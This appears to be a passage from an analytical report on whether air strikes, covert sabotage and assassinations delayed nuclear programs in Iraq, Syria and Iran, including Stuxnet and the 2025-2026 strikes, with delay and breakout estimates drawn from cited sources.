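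Saddam had at least as much reason to want a bomb after losing the 1991 war as he had after losing a reactor in 1981, and he still had thousands of trained staff and several surviving facilities. Yet the Iraq Survey Group later found no concerted effort to restart the program. The terms that ended the war allowed inspectors to search Iraq and destroy what they found, and sanctions limited what it could buy. No comparable inspections or sanctions had followed the 1981 strike.

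An attack that makes a government want a bomb more may therefore not lead to a bomb, if outsiders can control what the government does afterwards. Outsiders gained that control in Iraq only after Iraq lost a war, and a single air raid is unlikely to give it to them.

The first of two smaller attacks came on January 17, 1993, when the US Navy fired cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah, an enrichment-related plant near Baghdad that had survived the 1991 Gulf War largely intact. Fuhrmann credits this attack with significantly curtailing EMIS, Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment program. That seems to overstate its effect, since inspectors had been dismantling the program since that year. The United States fired the missiles to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections. Dolzikova notes that governments sometimes strike nuclear sites simply to show displeasure and resolve, and the length of the delay is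 a poor measure of success in such cases.

In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq again, in Operation Desert Fox. Its stated purpose was to weaken Iraq's programs for weapons of mass destruction, but it seems to have hit only one site of nuclear importance, a plant with machine tools useful for developing centrifuges. The inspectors left Iraq just before the attack and did not return for almost four years. While they were gone, American intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. Braut-Hegghammer warned about a false sense of security, but the loss of inspectors can also lead to false alarm.

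### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

The Syrian case comes closest to what supporters of strikes hope for. In the years before 2007, Syria secretly built a reactor at Al Kibar, in the eastern desert, with North Korean help. American intelligence officials later described it as a graphite-moderated reactor for producing plutonium. They said it was nearly ready to operate but that Syria had not yet loaded the fuel.

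The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb Syria's reactor. Bush refused. He wrote in his memoirs that the air force could destroy the target easily, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification "would create severe blowback." He also thought the intelligence did not firmly establish that the reactor was part of a weapons program. Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, feared that an attack would start a war. His Israeli counterpart, Meir Dagan, was sure that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would do nothing if Israel attacked covertly and said nothing about it.

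Israel bombed the Syrian reactor on September 6, 2007, and satellite photographs show that the raid flattened the building, as Rodman notes in a survey of such raids. Dagan's prediction proved correct. Olmert told Assad, through the Turkish prime minister, that Israel planned no further action and would not publicize the raid if Assad did not. Syria complained to the United Nations that Israel had breached its airspace, but claimed that the attack had caused no damage. It bulldozed the ruins and put up a new building. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018.

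Syria never rebuilt the reactor, but in 2026 it emerged that the country still held 27 tons of nuclear material linked to the site, including uranium concentrate. Its new government agreed to have the material removed.

### Why Syria did not react as Iraq had

One explanation is that Syria depended on its supplier. North Korea provided the design and the technicians, and Syria had no obvious way to build another reactor alone. But Fuhrmann and Kreps describe Iraq as dependent on foreign help too. Iraq lost its supplier in 1981 and responded by choosing a method that its own engineers could copy from published work. It had oil money, trained physicists and a large stock of uranium. Syria was poorer and seems to have had much less expertise. Dependence therefore probably matters, but only when a state also lacks the means to find another route.

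Israel's silence after the 2007 strike may also have helped keep Syria from rebuilding. Saddam had lost a famous reactor to an enemy who boasted about it on television, while Assad could deny that he had lost anything. A leader who has not been publicly humiliated has less need to show defiance, and one who claims he never had a reactor can't easily call on his country to replace it.

Syria was also under more suspicion than Iraq had been. After 1981, Iraq could present itself as a law-abiding victim and use its good standing in the NPT as cover, but Syria had broken its safeguards obligations by hiding the reactor. IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium at the site in 2008 and kept asking for access to other places. A second secret project would therefore have been riskier than Iraq's was.

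All of this is partly guesswork. Historians can explain Saddam's decisions from captured records and interviews with his scientists, but they have little comparable material from Syria.

Syria also had little time to show its intentions, because civil war broke out in March 2011, three and a half years after the raid. Eisenstadt's estimate of five to seven years to replace a plutonium-producing reactor implies that even a determined Syrian government would not have finished one before late 2012, by which time it was losing control of the region where the first had stood. The lack of any visible sign of a new program before the war is weak evidence that there was none, since at the same point after the 1981 raid, Iraq's enrichment program was well under way and the CIA did not know about it.

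The war also makes the benefit of the raid harder to judge. If the reactor had started up in late 2007 and worked well, it might have produced enough plutonium for one or more bombs before the fighting began. Syria would also have needed a workable weapon design and a plant to separate the plutonium, and whether it had made progress on either is uncertain. The raid may have prevented a Syrian bomb, or destroyed a reactor that a bankrupt government would have abandoned in 2012. It did at least ensure that eastern Syria had no working reactor when the jihadist group Islamic State overran the area.

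### The programs that nobody attacked

States consider attacking nuclear programs more often than they attack them. Fuhrmann and Kreps's earlier statistical study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), covers attacks that states made or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. The study counts an attack as seriously considered if a leader authorized it but it never took place, if the government asked another country to join in, or if leaders or cabinet members argued for it in private.

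The best-known targets that did not yet have a bomb, or were only just acquiring one, include these:

| Program | Who considered attacking | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| China, early 1960s | United States | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel, 1967 | Egypt | Widely believed to have built its first bombs around that time |
| South Africa, 1970s | Soviet Union | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |
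| Pakistan, 1970s and 1980s | United States, India, Israel | Tested bombs in 1998 |
| North Korea, 1991 to 1994 | South Korea, United States | Tested a bomb in 2006 |

Some of these plans were well advanced. President Kennedy's officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs. Fuhrmann reports that Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Kahuta, Pakistan's enrichment plant, but that India called it off at the last minute.

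All five of these programs produced nuclear weapons. Other states attacked four programs before they had a bomb, in Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria, and none of the four had produced one by 2007. This contrast alone is not enough to conclude that strikes work extremely well.

The comparison is misleading, mostly because wars obscure what the attacks achieved. Germany's program ended when the Allies occupied the country, and Iraq's ended after its defeat in 1991. Syria's civil war broke out before it was clear whether the government would try again. In Iran, the attacks hit a power station rather than a weapons facility. If these states had stayed at peace for another twenty years, some of them might have finished a bomb, whether the attacks had slowed their programs or spurred them on.

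Hostility between states helps explain why the programs that were attacked also suffered wars. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states are more likely to attack or consider attacking a nuclear program if they have already fought its owner, and if the owner is highly authoritarian. A state with violent enemies is also more likely to be invaded or suffer a crushing defeat, whether or not anyone bombs its reactors. The same hostility that leads to a strike can therefore lead to a war that ends the program, making the strike appear more effective than it was.

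Attackers also prefer targets they can destroy. Israel could hope to stop Iraq or Syria by hitting one building, and according to the BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*, neither country retaliated. China was a far more dangerous target. If governments mostly carry out the attacks that look easy, the record will overstate what a strike on a large, dispersed and well-defended program would achieve. Bas and Coe found that states tend to consider attacks when a program seems close to success, which biases the record in the other direction.

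How much the likely consequences of an attack deter governments is disputed. In a 2009 working paper based on the same data, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deters attackers, and that states will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough. Yet such concerns appear in individual cases. Indian officials worried that other countries would condemn them for bombing Kahuta, and Bush gave a similar reason for not bombing Al Kibar. Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States did not attack China and North Korea partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. These fears may have decided particular cases without producing a pattern across all of them. Leaders may also cite such fears when they have other reasons for not attacking.

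North Korea's case shows that a threatened attack can also delay a program. In 1994 the American defense secretary, William Perry, was, by his own later account, prepared to risk a war to stop the North Korean program. The crisis ended with the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production for about eight years. North Korea secretly worked on enrichment during the freeze, and it tested a bomb in 2006. But inspectors could watch the frozen reactor, so the pause in plutonium production is better documented than the delay from any of the air strikes.

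## Covert sabotage of Iran's program before 2025

Sabotage may spare the target the humiliation of a public loss to an obvious attacker, so it might delay a program without provoking the response that followed the 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) distinguishes covert operations, whose sponsor stays hidden, from clandestine ones, which the target does not notice. The computer attack on Iran's centrifuges was clandestine for its first few years, and Iran blamed its own engineers for the damage. When killings and explosions followed, Iran knew it was under attack and usually accused Israel.

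### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, caused centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, to fail far more often than usual, starting in about 2008. The instruments showed nothing wrong during the failures. Iran shut down large blocks of machines and fired scientists.

Vićić and colleagues describe the Stuxnet worm as President George W. Bush's middle course between bombing Natanz and doing nothing. Barack Obama stepped up the operation and told aides that if it failed, Israel might attack before sanctions and diplomacy had time to work.

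Stuxnet could stay hidden only if it did its damage slowly. One participant explained that if the centrifuges had all broken at once, Iran would probably have worked out why. A coding error later let the worm spread outside Iran, and security experts in Belarus discovered it in 2010.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond published the best-known estimate of the damage in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010). They inferred from IAEA reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. They could not rule out bad parts as the cause, but Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, had admitted that hostile software caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges.

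### How long Stuxnet delayed Iran

Early claims about the delay were large. Kaspersky Lab, a security company, thought Stuxnet might have set Iran back by five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* *Stuxnet*, an article in Inquiries Journal, reports that American officials claimed a delay of 18 months to two years. When Meir Dagan retired as head of Mossad in January 2011, he said technical difficulties would keep Iran from having a bomb before 2015.

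The inspectors' data do not show a long setback. Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, when many of the centrifuges seem to have broken. Jones (2011) calculated in *What Cyber Attack?* that monthly output was 60% higher by early 2011 than in 2009.

In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) concluded from such data that the worm was neither very effective nor well timed, and may even have helped Iran. Iran learned from it to protect its plants better against computer attacks. The worm also led other countries to believe that the program had suffered a major setback, "leaving Iran to progress quietly."

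Output might have risen faster without Stuxnet, as Barzashka acknowledged, so its rise does not prove that the worm caused no delay. In a follow-up that Dawn reported in February 2011, Albright, Brannan and Walrond agreed that the worm had not slowed the buildup of enriched uranium, but argued that it had delayed the plant's expansion. Iran was also short of materials, and Iran Times gives their estimate that it could build only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type in all. It had already installed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakage, so losing another 1,000 to the worm was a substantial setback.

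The plant also ran less efficiently for some time afterwards. Albright and Walrond (2011) found in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* that output was still growing but that Iran needed disproportionately more machines to achieve it. Stuxnet may not have been the cause, because the centrifuges had always been unreliable.

Jones's figures allow a rough estimate of the loss. In February 2011, about 5,200 centrifuges at Natanz were producing about 90 kilograms of enriched uranium a month. A thousand of them would have produced about 17 kilograms a month, so losing that many for a year would have reduced Iran's output by the equivalent of about ten weeks' production. Another 2,800 centrifuges were installed but idle. If Stuxnet alone had kept them all idle for a year, the loss would have been about six and a half months' production. These estimates fit the judgment of Vićić and colleagues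 that the disruption lasted less than a year.

Even this was a delay in producing low-enriched uranium rather than in getting a bomb. Jones calculated that in early 2011 Iran already had enough low-enriched uranium to make the core of one weapon, and could have enriched it to weapons grade in a little over two months. *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, published by the United States Institute of Peace, gives the American estimate as about a year. On either estimate, Iran had no bomb mainly because it had not decided to build one. Dagan's forecast for 2015 came true, but for this reason it is little evidence of what sabotage achieved.

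### Making a program look hopeless

Vićić and colleagues think Stuxnet's most important effect was to make Iran doubt its own scientists. In their mathematical model, a state under sanctions continues a program only if the program's value, multiplied by its chance of success, is greater than the cost of the sanctions. Hidden sabotage makes success look less likely. But a state that suspects sabotage will blame some of its failures on it, and conclude that its engineers are better than their results suggest.

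Suppose sanctions cost the state 30% of what the program is worth, so it gives up if it thinks the chance of success is below 30%. Suppose also that sabotage makes the chance look half as good as it really is. With these invented values, the model gives the following results:

| Chance, in the state's view, that its rival can sabotage it | With sabotage, it gives up if the true chance of success is below | Without sabotage, it gives up if the true chance is below |
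|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 32% | 16% |

Sabotage can trick a state with little suspicion into abandoning a program that had an even chance of working. A very suspicious state behaves almost as if nobody were sabotaging it, but the attacker still has to continue. If the attacks stop, the state will keep blaming sabotage for its ordinary failures and become overconfident in its program.

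Iran did become more suspicious after it learned about Stuxnet. It accused Israel soon after a fire at Natanz in 2020, and Israel's defense minister replied that not everything that happened in Iran was necessarily Israel's doing. The model therefore helps explain why sabotage had, in Eisenstadt's judgment, reached diminishing returns by 2021.

There is less evidence that Stuxnet led Iran to negotiate. Vićić and colleagues note that Iran became more willing to talk after the operation began, but admit that nobody can know what Iran would have done without it. Iran had already agreed to suspend enrichment in talks with European governments in 2003 and 2004, before the worm existed. The talks that led to the 2015 deal also followed much harsher oil and banking sanctions in 2012 and the election of a new president, Hassan Rouhani, in 2013.

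A more modest claim is that Stuxnet bought time for diplomacy. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, a Christian Science Monitor opinion piece, argues that there are strong reasons to believe this. If Obama was right that Israel might otherwise have attacked, a delay of a few months could have mattered a lot. Bas and Coe saw a risk in making a rival less willing to strike, but Obama wanted Israel to be less willing.

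### The killings of scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranians whom Iran described as nuclear scientists. Bombs on or near their vehicles killed three, and one was shot. A fifth target, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bombing in November 2010 and soon became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. Iran blamed Israel and the United States, and the United States denied involvement.

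There is no good estimate of how long these deaths delayed the program. They did not visibly slow enrichment. The Cato Institute reports that Iran's low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, a period that includes both Stuxnet and the killings. By then enrichment was an industrial operation with many trained staff. Weapon design depended on fewer people, so losing an expert there could have caused a longer delay, but only if Iran had resumed the work.

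The killings provoked a response. Israel blamed Iran for bomb attacks on Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia in February 2012. Abbasi later claimed that saboteurs had infiltrated the IAEA. If Iran's leaders believed him, the killings gave them a reason to restrict inspections.

### The explosion of July 2020

On July 2, 2020, an explosion and fire wrecked a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iranian officials said this would delay centrifuge production by several months, while outside experts estimated one or two years (Rouhi 2020, *Explosion at Natanz*). The longer estimates are plausible because the workshop was reportedly Iran's only site for assembling advanced centrifuges in large numbers, with capacity for several thousand a year.

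Iran promised a larger workshop and said it would work around the clock to make up the lost time, but it did not raise its enrichment level. Rouhi warned that sabotage would strengthen hardliners who wanted to expand the program and limit inspections, and one member of parliament was already accusing inspectors of spying. Parliament acted on such demands five months later, after another attack.

### From Fakhrizadeh's death to the December 2020 law

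On Friday, November 27, 2020, attackers ambushed and killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons program that Iran suspended in 2003. That Sunday, 232 of the 246 members of parliament present voted to treat a bill on the nuclear program as urgent (Tasnim, *Iranian MPs Discuss Bill on Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions*, 2020). Parliament passed the bill on Tuesday, and the Guardian Council, which reviews all Iranian laws, approved a modified version on Wednesday.

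The law required Iran to produce at least 120 kilograms of 20% enriched uranium a year, according to the translation in NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*. It also required Iran to stop applying the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access, unless other countries lifted oil and banking sanctions within two months. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and ended the extra access in February.

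The Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* says only that the killing "likely accelerated" the law. Fassihi and Sanger (2020), in *Iran Moves to Increase Uranium Enrichment and Bar Nuclear Inspectors*, presented the law as a response to the killing, but parliament is unlikely to have written it in two days. The bill's sponsor justified it by citing the sanctions the United States had reimposed even though Iran had kept to the deal. It was officially titled a plan to lift sanctions.

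The killing probably still affected the outcome. President Rouhani, who had to carry out the law, opposed it as harmful to diplomacy. EA WorldView notes that before the killing, his government had responded to the American withdrawal by enriching to 4.5% and installing advanced centrifuges, but had stayed below 20%. The killing made it much harder for him to argue for restraint.

### From the April 2021 blackout to 60% enrichment

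On April 11, 2021, Natanz lost power after an apparent act of sabotage. Albright told The Intercept (2021) that the aim was probably to destroy centrifuges, since Iran could easily restore the electricity. Intelligence officials told The New York Times that restoring production could take at least nine months.

Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, its highest level yet, and it began within a week. Rouhani called this a response to the attack. The foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, promised to fill Natanz with advanced centrifuges that could enrich several times as much as the old ones. Iran made the 60% uranium in a separate pilot plant with a fairly small number of advanced machines, so the damage in the main hall did not prevent it.

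The timing strongly suggests that the blackout prompted the decision, but Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had already said in February 2021, seven weeks before the blackout, that Iran might enrich to 60% if the country needed it.

### Sabotage or the American withdrawal

A step that follows an attack is not always a response to it. In January 2010 a bomb killed the physicist Massoud Ali-Mohammadi, and a month later Iran began enriching uranium to 20% for the first time. But Iran had announced its decision to enrich to that level after talks about foreign fuel for a research reactor in Tehran stalled.

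Iran probably would not have taken the steps of 2020 and 2021 if the United States had not withdrawn from the nuclear deal. Iran stayed within the deal's main limits until 2019, a year after the American withdrawal, even though Israeli agents had stolen its nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in January 2018. Theft is milder than sabotage, but Iran's continued compliance suggests that it could tolerate a hostile operation while it still hoped to benefit from the deal.

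The US withdrawal from the nuclear deal explains the timing less well. For two and a half years, Iran responded to it in small steps, many of them easy to reverse. Then Iran raised its enrichment level from under 5% to 60% in less than five months, soon after the killing of a nuclear scientist and a blackout at the Natanz enrichment plant.

But Joe Biden's election in November 2020 had also given Iran a reason to press for sanctions relief. The law's two-month deadline fell early in his presidency, and Deccan Herald describes the timing as apparently deliberate. The blackout came days after talks on restoring the deal began in Vienna, where a higher enrichment level gave Iran more to bargain with.

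The withdrawal and the sanctions therefore seem to have been the main cause of the expansion, though sabotage probably made it happen sooner and in larger steps. As far as American intelligence knew in 2025, sabotage had not led Iran to resume a secret weapons program like Iraq's after 1981.

### What the 2015 deal achieved by comparison

Stuxnet took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service. Under the 2015 deal, Iran put about 13,000 into storage, where inspectors could watch them, and gave up almost all its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that this lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Breakout time stayed at about that level from early 2016 until Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in mid-2019.

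The deal also delayed the opening of the workshop that exploded in 2020. Iran started building it in 2012, left it unused after signing the deal, and opened it in June 2018, a month after the United States withdrew. The deal thus delayed mass assembly of advanced centrifuges by about three years, while outside experts estimated that the explosion delayed it by one or two.

Delays from sabotage also cannot simply be added together. The estimates for the July 2020 explosion and the April 2021 blackout total about two or three years at most, but they concern different parts of the program, and Iran could advance in one while it repaired another. By October 2023, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*, Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks, and it already had some uranium enriched to 60%, which it could have used directly in a crude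 device.

The 2015 nuclear deal had weaknesses that sabotage does not share. It required sanctions relief, its main limits would have expired over the following 10 to 15 years, and it left Iran's stored centrifuges intact. It also depended on the United States remaining a party. Sabotage does not need Iran's consent, and a change of US administration does not undo the damage.

Sabotage can support diplomacy if the delay gives negotiators time, as Obama hoped. But in 2021 the sabotage took place during negotiations. Vićić and colleagues found no sign that it weakened Iran's position, and the talks stalled while Iran continued to enrich uranium.

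## How long the 2025 and 2026 attacks delayed Iran

By the spring of 2025, Iran was adding about one bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 60% to its stock every month. The IAEA reported on May 31 that the stock had grown by nearly half since February, to just over 408 kilograms. On June 13 Israel began a twelve-day campaign, bombing nuclear sites and killing leading nuclear scientists. The United States attacked once, on June 22, dropping fourteen bunker-buster bombs from B-2 bombers and firing cruise missiles from a submarine.

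### What the June 2025 strikes destroyed

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz and Fordow. Isfahan had a plant that converted uranium from one chemical form to another, and a tunnel complex where Iran stored enriched uranium.

According to CSIS, Israeli intelligence reportedly concluded that the bombs had completely destroyed the buildings above ground at Natanz and that the underground halls seemed to have collapsed. It also found major damage at Fordow, which lies 80 to 90 meters down, but analysts could not tell whether the halls there had collapsed. At Isfahan, it concluded that the attacks had destroyed the conversion plant and damaged the tunnels. The United States reportedly used only cruise missiles at Isfahan because the tunnels are deeper than Fordow, probably too deep even for its largest bunker busters. The missiles hit the entrances and may not have harmed what was inside.

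Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, testified that it was "extremely unlikely" that any centrifuges had survived at the three sites, because centrifuges are so sensitive. The leaked Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) report had found some intact. Later evidence supported Grossi's assessment. Albright's think tank, the Institute for Science and International Security, concluded that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Iranian officials also say that the damage has stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

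Iran probably had centrifuges outside the bombed plants, and CSIS thinks there may have been thousands. Iran had not let the IAEA monitor centrifuge production since early 2021.

### The war of 2026 and the position in December

The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. Stopping Iran from getting a bomb was one of their declared aims, but most of the strikes hit other targets. In May, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters that American attacks had concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, leadership and arms industry. Israel had struck several significant nuclear facilities, including a uranium-processing plant in late March.

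The United States and Iran agreed on a truce on April 7 and signed a memorandum in mid-June. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. But American strikes were still going on in July, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). By late August Washington was turning from bombing to economic pressure, according to Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026).

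In November President Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vice President JD Vance, who had been involved in the talks, to focus on domestic matters. Iran's security chief repeated that Iran's enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) reported that Trump was considering new strikes. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) called escalation by Trump unlikely after midterm elections that many saw as a verdict against the war.

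As of December 2026, Iran still has its uranium but has no enrichment plant that outsiders know to be working. Inspectors have never seen one plant, which Iran declared to the IAEA the day before Israel attacked in 2025. Diplomats think it is in the Isfahan tunnels, but the IAEA does not know its exact location or condition, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

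### Estimates from a few months to five years

The leaked DIA report gave the lowest estimate of the delay, and Fortune (2025) and other outlets covered it within days of the American strikes. In July 2025 the Pentagon put the setback at about two years. The highest estimate, three to five years, comes from *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026). Ben-Yishai, a columnist for the Israeli news site Ynet, drew on conversations with anonymous experts, so this is not an official Israeli figure.

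| Source | Date | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA, leaked | June 2025 | A few months | Setback to the program |
| Tulsi Gabbard | June 2025 | Years | Time to rebuild the three main sites |
| Israel's atomic energy agency, reported by CSIS | June 2025 | Could last as long as Iran cannot get at nuclear material | Setback to the program |
| CSIS | After the June 2025 strikes | 1 to 3 months with the 60% stock, at least 6 to 12 without it | Breakout time |
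| Pentagon | July 2025 | About 2 years | Setback to the program |
| American intelligence agencies, reported by Slattery and colleagues | Summer 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | 9 to 12 months, up from 3 to 6 | Time to produce the uranium and build a bomb |
| Ben-Yishai | June 2026 | 3 to 5 years | Setback to the program, after both campaigns |

The IAEA's quarterly reports contain no estimate of the delay. They cover what material Iran has declared and what inspectors can verify.

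The estimate from the American intelligence agencies is the most informative because they estimated the same thing before and after the strikes. Their estimate of the time Iran would need for a bomb rose by about six months. The leaked DIA report, which the administration rejected, was close to the agencies' later estimate if its "few months" also referred to the time needed for a bomb.

These figures are estimates of how much longer Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to. They are not delays in the strict sense, because as far as American intelligence knew, Iran had not made that decision. In May 2026, almost a year after the June strikes, the agencies still put the figure at nine to twelve months, so they evidently did not think Iran had moved closer to a bomb since then.

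### Why the estimates differ

The longer estimates of the delay mostly come from counting what the bombs destroyed. Iran needed many years to build its plants at Natanz and Fordow, and it would need years to restore them. But according to CSIS, Mossad reportedly assumed that Iran would abandon the bombed sites and move to new ones, while American intelligence seemed to expect repairs. If Mossad was right, the time needed to rebuild the old plants has little effect on when Iran could have a bomb.

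Vance and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the fate of the stockpile hardly mattered, because the strikes had destroyed the conversion plant along with the enrichment plants. Their argument has some merit. Iran stores most of its 60% enriched uranium as uranium hexafluoride, and a bomb's core has to be metal. Even if the uranium and some spare centrifuges survived, Iran would still need somewhere to convert the uranium to metal. But a single core takes so little uranium that a workshop much smaller than the Isfahan plant might be enough.

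The delay caused by the loss of scientists is the hardest to estimate in months. Albright told Slattery and colleagues that the killings had made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended. He accepted that bombing cannot erase knowledge, but thought that an attacker could destroy practical know-how. An expert's experience of making explosive charges fire together may be lost even if documents and textbooks survive, and that loss might cause a test to fail rather than delay the bomb.

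Estimates of the delay also depend on how close Iran was to a weapon before the strikes. CSIS reports that by March 2024 American and Israeli sources had seen signs of work relevant to a nuclear weapon, including computer modeling and tests that set off explosives at several points at once. In October 2024 Israel destroyed a building at Parchin, a military site, where it suspected such research. By February 2025 the United States and Israel had apparently detected a team of scientists looking for a faster route to a cruder weapon. American intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Mossad had thought Iran much closer to a crude device, so even if both countries expected Iran to have a weapon by the same date after the strikes, Israel's estimate of the delay would be longer.

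### Where the 60% uranium is

Most reports give Iran's stock as 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is an estimate for June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. The IAEA wrote in its September 1, 2026 report that it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). News stories have repeated the same number for a year and a half because the agency has been unable to check it.

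Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported that the IAEA and Western governments believe most of the uranium is intact. Slattery and colleagues wrote that the IAEA thought about half was in the Isfahan tunnels. A more detailed assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), puts 265 to 287 kilograms at Isfahan, up to 80 at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. If Fordow holds 80, that leaves about 75 to 95 of Iran's 440 kilograms at Natanz. One passage in the Ynet article places 440 kilograms at Isfahan, but that is the total for the whole country.

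Whether Iran can reach this uranium matters as much as where it is. In 2025, Israeli officials thought the strikes had buried it under Isfahan and Fordow. Ynet reported that by August 2026 American intelligence agencies believed Iranians could still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow access point. The containers are about the size of scuba tanks, so moving them would not take heavy equipment. Iran might retrieve some of the uranium, but it could hardly count on doing so unseen, since the site is under continuous surveillance. The Arms Control Association wrote that in November 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance and asked for access.

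### How a short breakout fits with years of rebuilding

The enrichment still to be done is small. Suppose a bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium at 90%, the amount CSIS uses, and that the centrifuges leave behind waste at 20%. The uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out, so the amount of 60% uranium needed is

25 × (0.90 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) ≈ 44 kilograms.

Iran's 440.9 kilograms would therefore be enough for ten bombs. By the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, it would be enough for nine. The uranium thought to be at Isfahan would alone be enough for about six. By the standard formula for separation work, enriching from 60% to 90% takes little more than 1% of the work needed to reach 90% from natural uranium. Grossi has stressed that having material for up to ten bombs does not mean Iran has a bomb, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says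 it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

Now suppose Iran can reach its uranium and has 1,500 advanced centrifuges in storage, about 7% of the number it lost and roughly enough for nine cascades. CSIS cites expert estimates that Iran could install nine cascades in about six weeks, enrich enough uranium for one bomb in another 5 to 10 days, and enrich about 400 kilograms in 60 days. The example also assumes, using invented figures, that work on the weapon takes nine months and runs in parallel, and that Iran can make 300 new centrifuges a month.

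| Goal | Time from the decision |
|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | About 7 weeks |
| Weapons-grade uranium from nearly the whole stock | A little over 3 months |
| A finished bomb | 9 months |
| As many centrifuges as before the strikes | Almost 6 years |

All four rows describe Iran on the same day, yet an official could cite the first as evidence that the strikes had failed and the last as evidence that they had crippled the program. The assumed rate of 300 centrifuges a month is also high. In one scenario, CSIS assumed that Iran could make only 75 to 100 a month after the strikes. At 100 a month, the estimate in the last row would rise to about 17 years.

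Before the attacks, Iran could have enriched its whole 60% stock to weapons grade in less than a month, according to the *Iran Nuclear Tracker September 2025 Quarterly Update* (2025) from JINSA, an American group that advocates close military ties with Israel. In the example, the strikes therefore more than tripled the time needed to produce enough material for a small arsenal. The longer enrichment time did not delay the first bomb, because the work on the weapon takes longer than the enrichment.

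If Iran cannot get at its more highly enriched uranium, it would have to begin with material at 2% to 5%, and CSIS estimates that breakout would then take "at least 6-12 months." The steps it lists would take longer, between 9 and 17 months in total, if Iran took them one after another: six months to a year to restore its capacity, 10 to 12 weeks to set up the cascades, and one to two months to enrich the uranium. Enrichment would then be the slower task and would determine the date of the first bomb. Sealing the tunnels permanently would therefore delay a bomb more than destroying 20,000 centrifuges did.

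The strikes also stopped Iran's stock of enriched uranium from growing, a large effect that estimates of the time to a first bomb leave out. At the pace of early 2025, Iran would have added nearly 800 kilograms by December 2026, enough for another 17 or 18 bombs. Iran might have stopped sooner, since it was negotiating with the United States when Israel attacked. But if those talks had failed, it would now have material for nearly 30 bombs instead of 10.

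### How confident the assessments were

DIA analysts wrote their report within days of the strikes and had low confidence in it. They had little information, and some of it may have been wrong. American officials changed their account of the uranium within a week. Vance first suggested that Iran had moved it before the strikes, while Trump, Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later indicated that it had still been at the sites. Grossi said that Iran's foreign minister told him on the first day of the war about "special measures" to protect nuclear material, which Grossi took to mean that Iran had moved it.

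Later estimates drew on more evidence. By May 2026 several American agencies had studied the program independently, and Reuters' sources described a broad consensus, with some outliers. Satellite images, intercepted messages and Iran's behavior had made it clearer what had happened to the plants. But knowledge of the uranium became less certain as more time passed since the last inspection.

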